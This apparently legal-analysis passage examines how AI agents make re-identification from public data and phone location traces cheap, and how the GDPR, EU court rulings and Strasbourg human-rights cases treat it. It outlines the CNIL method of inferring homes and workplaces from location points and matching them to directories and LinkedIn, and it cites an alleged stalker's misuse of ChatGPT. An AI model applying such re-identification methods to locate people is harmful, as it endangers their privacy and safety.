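OpenAI may find it harder to argue in a California case that it could not have known. An anonymous woman alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged and deactivated her former boyfriend's account in August 2025, and that an employee restored it the next day even though the chats named people he was stalking. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he allegedly used ChatGPT to write false psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. A judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to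 Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it suspended him on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation.

None of these plaintiffs claims that a model found the victim, so a win for them would help Joan mainly on the question of duty. It could also give companies a reason to examine fewer chats, if it made them liable only for dangers they had noticed. Yet the Florida man's former girlfriend may be safer because OpenAI examined his chats. The rule in *Remsburg* avoids that incentive, because a seller cannot escape its duty by declining to learn who is asking.

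## European law, under which public data is still personal data

The exposure of Jeffrey Burrill in 2021 led researchers at the CNIL, France's data protection authority, to ask whether they could obtain similar data about people in France. A data broker gave them a week of phone locations as a free sample. *WhereUAt* (Pialat, 2023) describes how they then identified some of the phones' users.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such a file because it applies to information about an identifiable person, even if that information is public. A company that collects public traces in Europe therefore needs a lawful reason to do so, and it usually has to tell the people concerned.

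### Seven names in a day

The sample contained about 100 million location points in France from 8 to 15 October 2021, listed under 5 million advertising identifiers. According to Miras's *WereUAt* (2022), the researchers dropped every phone with fewer than ten points, which left about 800,000. To check that the data was genuine, they looked up a 20-kilometer race held in Paris that week and found phones that had followed its route.

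Like the Swiss team's agent, a program used timestamps to find each phone's likely home and workplace, and mapping software turned both into addresses. The researchers then picked 20 phones at random and searched for their owners, mainly using phone directories for the homes and LinkedIn for the workplaces. Within about a day, they found seven people whose home and workplace both matched a phone. They could follow all seven through the week, including on trips to the shops and to their children's school.

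Some searches gave the name of a neighbor, or all the names in an apartment building. A listed name could also belong to a landlord. Pialat does not report that the seven people confirmed the matches, so some could be wrong. With only 20 phones, the 35 percent success rate has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 15 to 59 percent. But even 15 percent of 800,000 phones would be 120,000 people.

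A researcher who searched for the owners of 20 phones a day would need 40,000 working days, or about 180 years, to cover all 800,000. The Swiss team's agent did similar work for $2.24 an attempt. This difference matters because the GDPR's definition of personal data depends partly on how much effort it takes to identify someone.

### When a phone's locations are personal data

The GDPR applies to any information relating to an "identified or identifiable" person, and it has no general exception for public information. If Joan Tillery lived in Lyon, the regulation would cover her post about the bus, her race result and her entry on the staff page. A company that collected any of these would take on duties toward her, whereas under *Katz* a person usually loses any claim to privacy in what she exposes to the public.

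Data without names is also personal data if somebody could identify the people in it. Recital 26, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that guides its interpretation, says to consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, whether by the holder of the data or by another person. The relevant factors include the cost and time needed, the available technology and technological developments.

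The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, published a draft explanation of this test, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, in July 2026. The guidelines define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. An advertising company that recognizes a device code and chooses ads for its owner has identified that owner. By this definition, the CNIL's sample was personal data even before anyone consulted a directory.

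The EU Court of Justice took a similarly broad view in *IAB Europe* (2024), holding that a string of characters recording a web user's choices about ad tracking was personal data. IAB Europe, the trade association behind the system, could not connect a string with a person by itself. The Court reasoned that the string could still be linked to an identifier such as the user's internet address, and that the association could require its members to supply the missing information.

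In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that data labelled with codes instead of names may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone from it. An EU agency had invited comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank, and it sent 1,104 of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random code instead of a name, and only the agency could trace the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees EU institutions, argued unsuccessfully that such data always remains personal.

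A data broker would find it hard to rely on that ruling. The recipient must be unable to identify people even by "cross-checking with other factors", and Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, notes that this includes comparison with public information. The Court also held that if the holder passes the data to others who could reasonably identify someone, the data is personal both for that transfer and for whatever the recipients do with it. The CNIL's researchers obtained their sample without having to give any real justification, so the broker could hardly know whether its customers were able to identify people.

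### Cheap identification and the limits of anonymity

*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* gives some companies a defense. For example, a firm that buys phone traces to plan bus routes could argue that it has no skilled analysts and no practical way to identify the phones' owners. An AI agent that does the analysts' work for a few dollars weakens this argument. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026), the report on the Swiss experiment, argues that such agents strengthen the case for treating re-identification as reasonably likely under Recital 26.

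The EDPB's draft supports them on several points. It counts web searches as a possible means of identification, along with techniques that a company could easily hire someone else to apply. It warns against relying on a company's lack of motive, since motives change and people can make identifications by accident. A clause in the sales contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban. The draft also treats a file as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. By that standard, the seller could not call a large file anonymous if an agent could name just a few dozen people in it.

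A company could reply that running the agent would break the law. The Court has said that a means of identification may not count if the law prohibits it. In its draft, the EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, but it allows evidence to the contrary, such as weak enforcement or earlier breaches. Someone who runs an agent on a private computer is hard to catch, so this defense should become less convincing as agents spread.

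AI agents probably make little difference to the legal status of brokers' location files, which were already personal data. They matter more for data that hospitals, universities or statistics offices released as anonymous when identifying people was harder. The EDPB writes that such data becomes personal again if identification becomes likely enough, and it recommends periodic checks. A publisher that discovers the problem can withdraw its own copy, but not the copies other people have downloaded. If the test for personal data is very broad, researchers may lose access to useful data because nobody can safely call it anonymous.

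In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data. Information would no longer count as personal data for one company merely because a later recipient could identify someone, which would help brokers. The EDPB and the Supervisor strongly urged lawmakers to reject the change in their joint opinion, *Digital Omnibus*. The member states' governments agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the current definition, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). A lawmaker drafting the European Parliament's position also opposes the change, as Tar (2026) reported in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*. The narrower definition looks unlikely to pass, though the governments still have to negotiate with Parliament.

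### A reason to collect and a duty to tell

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Consent is one, but Joan does not give it by posting in public. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) make this point about companies that collect web pages to train models. The guidelines, also a draft, do not cover searches for a particular person, but the same rule on consent applies.

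A company would more likely rely on its "legitimate interests". It must have a lawful and specific interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and Joan's interests must not outweigh its own. A process server who looks up her address to deliver court papers could probably meet these conditions. An employer that wants to know where job applicants spend their evenings would have trouble with the second and third. A company that sold her movement history to any customer would have an even weaker case, because it could not say what the buyers needed.

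Joan's expectations count too. She posted about the bus for friends and perhaps other passengers, and she probably did not expect a company to use the post to find her street. The EDPB also mentions a danger to free expression, because a model with web search could identify people who meant to write anonymously.

The company must also tell Joan what data it holds, why it holds it, and where it got it. If the data came from someone else, Article 14 normally gives the company at most a month to tell her. If she learned that a company had combined her race result with her staff page, she could object or ask it to delete the data. In the United States, a broker usually wouldn't have to tell her.

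A company does not have to contact people individually if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then publish the information. The CNIL issued a public notice about its own project so that people in the sample could exercise their rights. In the EDPB's draft examples, a developer with 20 years of old posts by perhaps millions of people, none of them directly named, can publish a notice, while one with recent messages from 5,000 people whose names and email addresses it knows must write to them.

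Under that reasoning, the exception should rarely help a company that uses an agent to find one person. Once the agent has identified Joan and her workplace, the company can hardly say it does not know how to reach her. The company may still withhold the notice if telling her would seriously impair the purpose of the search, as it might in an insurer's fraud investigation.

### Sensitive facts that a person has made public

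Stricter rules apply to information about a person's health, religion, politics or sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits its use unless an exception applies, and one exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public". The EU Court reads this exception narrowly, as covering only information that the person clearly and deliberately chose to make available to everyone.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, mentioned during a public panel discussion in Vienna that he is gay. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the Court accepted that he might have made that fact manifestly public. But it held that his statement did not allow Meta to collect other information about his sexual orientation, including from outside websites and apps, and combine it to choose advertisements for him. It also ruled that Meta may not use all the data it collects to target advertising without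 limits on time or type of data.

The ruling comes close to prohibiting aggregation, at least for sensitive information. Stating a fact in public does not give a company permission to gather everything else that points to it.

In a Lithuanian case from 2022, the EU Court also held that information can count as sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A spouse's name, for example, can reveal sexual orientation. Joan's friend published the pictures from the church hall, so Joan did not make them public herself. If an agent concluded from the pictures that she was religious, the company running the agent would probably need another exception. The conclusion could also be wrong, since many choirs rent church halls.

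### The neighbor and the chatbot

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone who kept an address book would need a legal ground for each entry. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly in two cases relevant to private searches.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), a church volunteer in Sweden made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues, including phone numbers and the news that one colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that publishing the information to an unlimited audience was clearly not a household activity. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man mounted a camera on his house after his windows had been broken several times. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The Court held that the household exemption did not apply because the camera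 pointed outward and covered part of a public space, but added that protecting his family and property could be a legitimate interest.

Suppose a neighbor in Lyon asks a chatbot once where Joan goes on Wednesdays and tells nobody the answer. He can make a good argument for the household exemption, because the GDPR's preamble gives keeping addresses and personal online activity as examples. If he posts the answer on an open neighborhood page, then under *Lindqvist*, the exemption doesn't apply. A neighbor who has an agent check every evening and keeps a private log is harder to classify. His continuing record of someone outside his household resembles Ryneš's camera more than an address book, though he could argue that he only reads web pages, whereas Ryneš filmed a street.

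Even if the exemption protects the neighbor, it does not protect the company that runs the chatbot. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. The company's duties depend mainly on whether it is a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, or a processor, which acts on a controller's behalf. The company could argue that it is a processor, since the neighbor chose Joan and wrote the question. But it designed how the agent searches, selects and combines pages, and decides how long to keep the conversation.

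The EU Court rejected a similar argument in *Google Spain* (2014), when it held that a search engine's operator is a controller even though other people wrote the pages the engine lists. The court reasoned that a search for someone's name gives users a "structured overview" of information that would otherwise be very hard to connect. This concern is much the same as the one behind practical obscurity in *Reporters Committee*, but here it creates duties for a private company. An agent's written summary is more structured than a list of links, so the provider of the neighbor's chatbot would probably be a controller for at least part of the work.

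That answer leaves practical difficulties. If the provider told Joan about every question concerning her, it would reveal what its users had asked. And if the neighbor runs a downloaded model on his own computer, no company takes part in the search. If the exemption applied to him, nobody would be responsible under the GDPR for the search itself, though he could still break laws against stalking.

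### The human rights court on conduct in public

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, hears complaints against 46 countries. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. When a government interferes with private life, the court asks whether the law authorized the interference and whether it was necessary for a legitimate purpose.

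*Rotaru v. Romania* (2000) concerned an intelligence file on Aurel Rotaru, with details of his studies, his politics and a criminal conviction, some of them more than 50 years old. The file also described him as a member of a far-right movement, but the member was another man with the same name. The Romanian government argued that much of the information in the file was public. The court replied that public information can fall within private life when the authorities systematically collect and store it. It found that Romania had violated Article 8 because its law set no proper limits on such files.

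In September 2010, less than a month after the D.C. Circuit decided *Maynard*, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on GPS tracking in *Uzun v. Germany*. Police investigating bombings had put a receiver in the car of Uzun's suspected accomplice and tracked the two men for about three months. The court found that this interfered with Uzun's private life, because the police had systematically recorded his movements in public and used them to draw up a pattern. But it found no violation, because the crimes were serious, less intrusive methods had failed, and German courts could review the surveillance afterward, even though no judge had approved it in advance.

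In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated a protester's rights to private life and free expression. Glukhin had traveled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of another protester, and police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel. The European Court accepted that police had used facial recognition first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro, where they arrested him. A Russian court fined him for not announcing his demonstration. The European Court considered such intrusive technology especially hard to justify against a peaceful protester.

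These rulings treat surveillance in public differently from American ones. In *Jones*, the justices had to find a search before Jones could object under the Fourth Amendment. Because the Strasbourg court does not always require a warrant, it can accept fairly easily that tracking affects private life and then approve the tracking. If a French detective had an agent compile and store three months of Joan's public posts, she would have a good argument under *Rotaru* that Article 8 applies. Whether she won would depend on French law, the safeguards and the seriousness of the crime. A single look at her post about the bus would probably not be an interference.

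### Rights that are hard to enforce

Police work against crime is covered by a separate EU directive rather than the GDPR. The directive requires a legal basis for using personal data but lets countries restrict people's rights to be informed and to access their data when these would hamper an investigation. National security lies outside EU data protection law, so an intelligence service that bought a data broker's file would answer mainly to national law and the European Court of Human Rights.

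Enforcement against companies can take years and end in a fine too small to deter most brokers. Complaints about IAB Europe's system reached the Belgian authority in 2019. The authority fined the association €250,000 in 2022, the EU Court ruled on the system's consent strings in 2024, and a Brussels court upheld the fine in May 2025.

The GDPR is even harder to enforce against companies abroad. It covers foreign companies that monitor the behavior of people in the EU, but regulators cannot easily collect fines from companies with no office or assets there. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on public web pages. The CNIL fined it €20 million in 2022 and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France. Clearview sent no proof that it had complied, so the CNIL imposed a further €5.2 million penalty the next year.

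The sale of phone locations has also continued. Pialat wrote in 2023 that data brokers had become an enforcement priority for the CNIL, but gave no details about the broker that had supplied the CNIL's sample. More than two years later, a group of journalists obtained another free sample, with 278 million location points from phones around Belgium. They found it "easy" to spy on senior EU officials, according to *Phone location data of top EU officials for sale, report finds* (Whittaker, 2025). The EDPB's draft on web scraping does not cover brokers that collect data only to supply it to others. Regulators also have to trace the data to its origin, but the CNIL's researchers never learned which apps had collected the locations in their sample.
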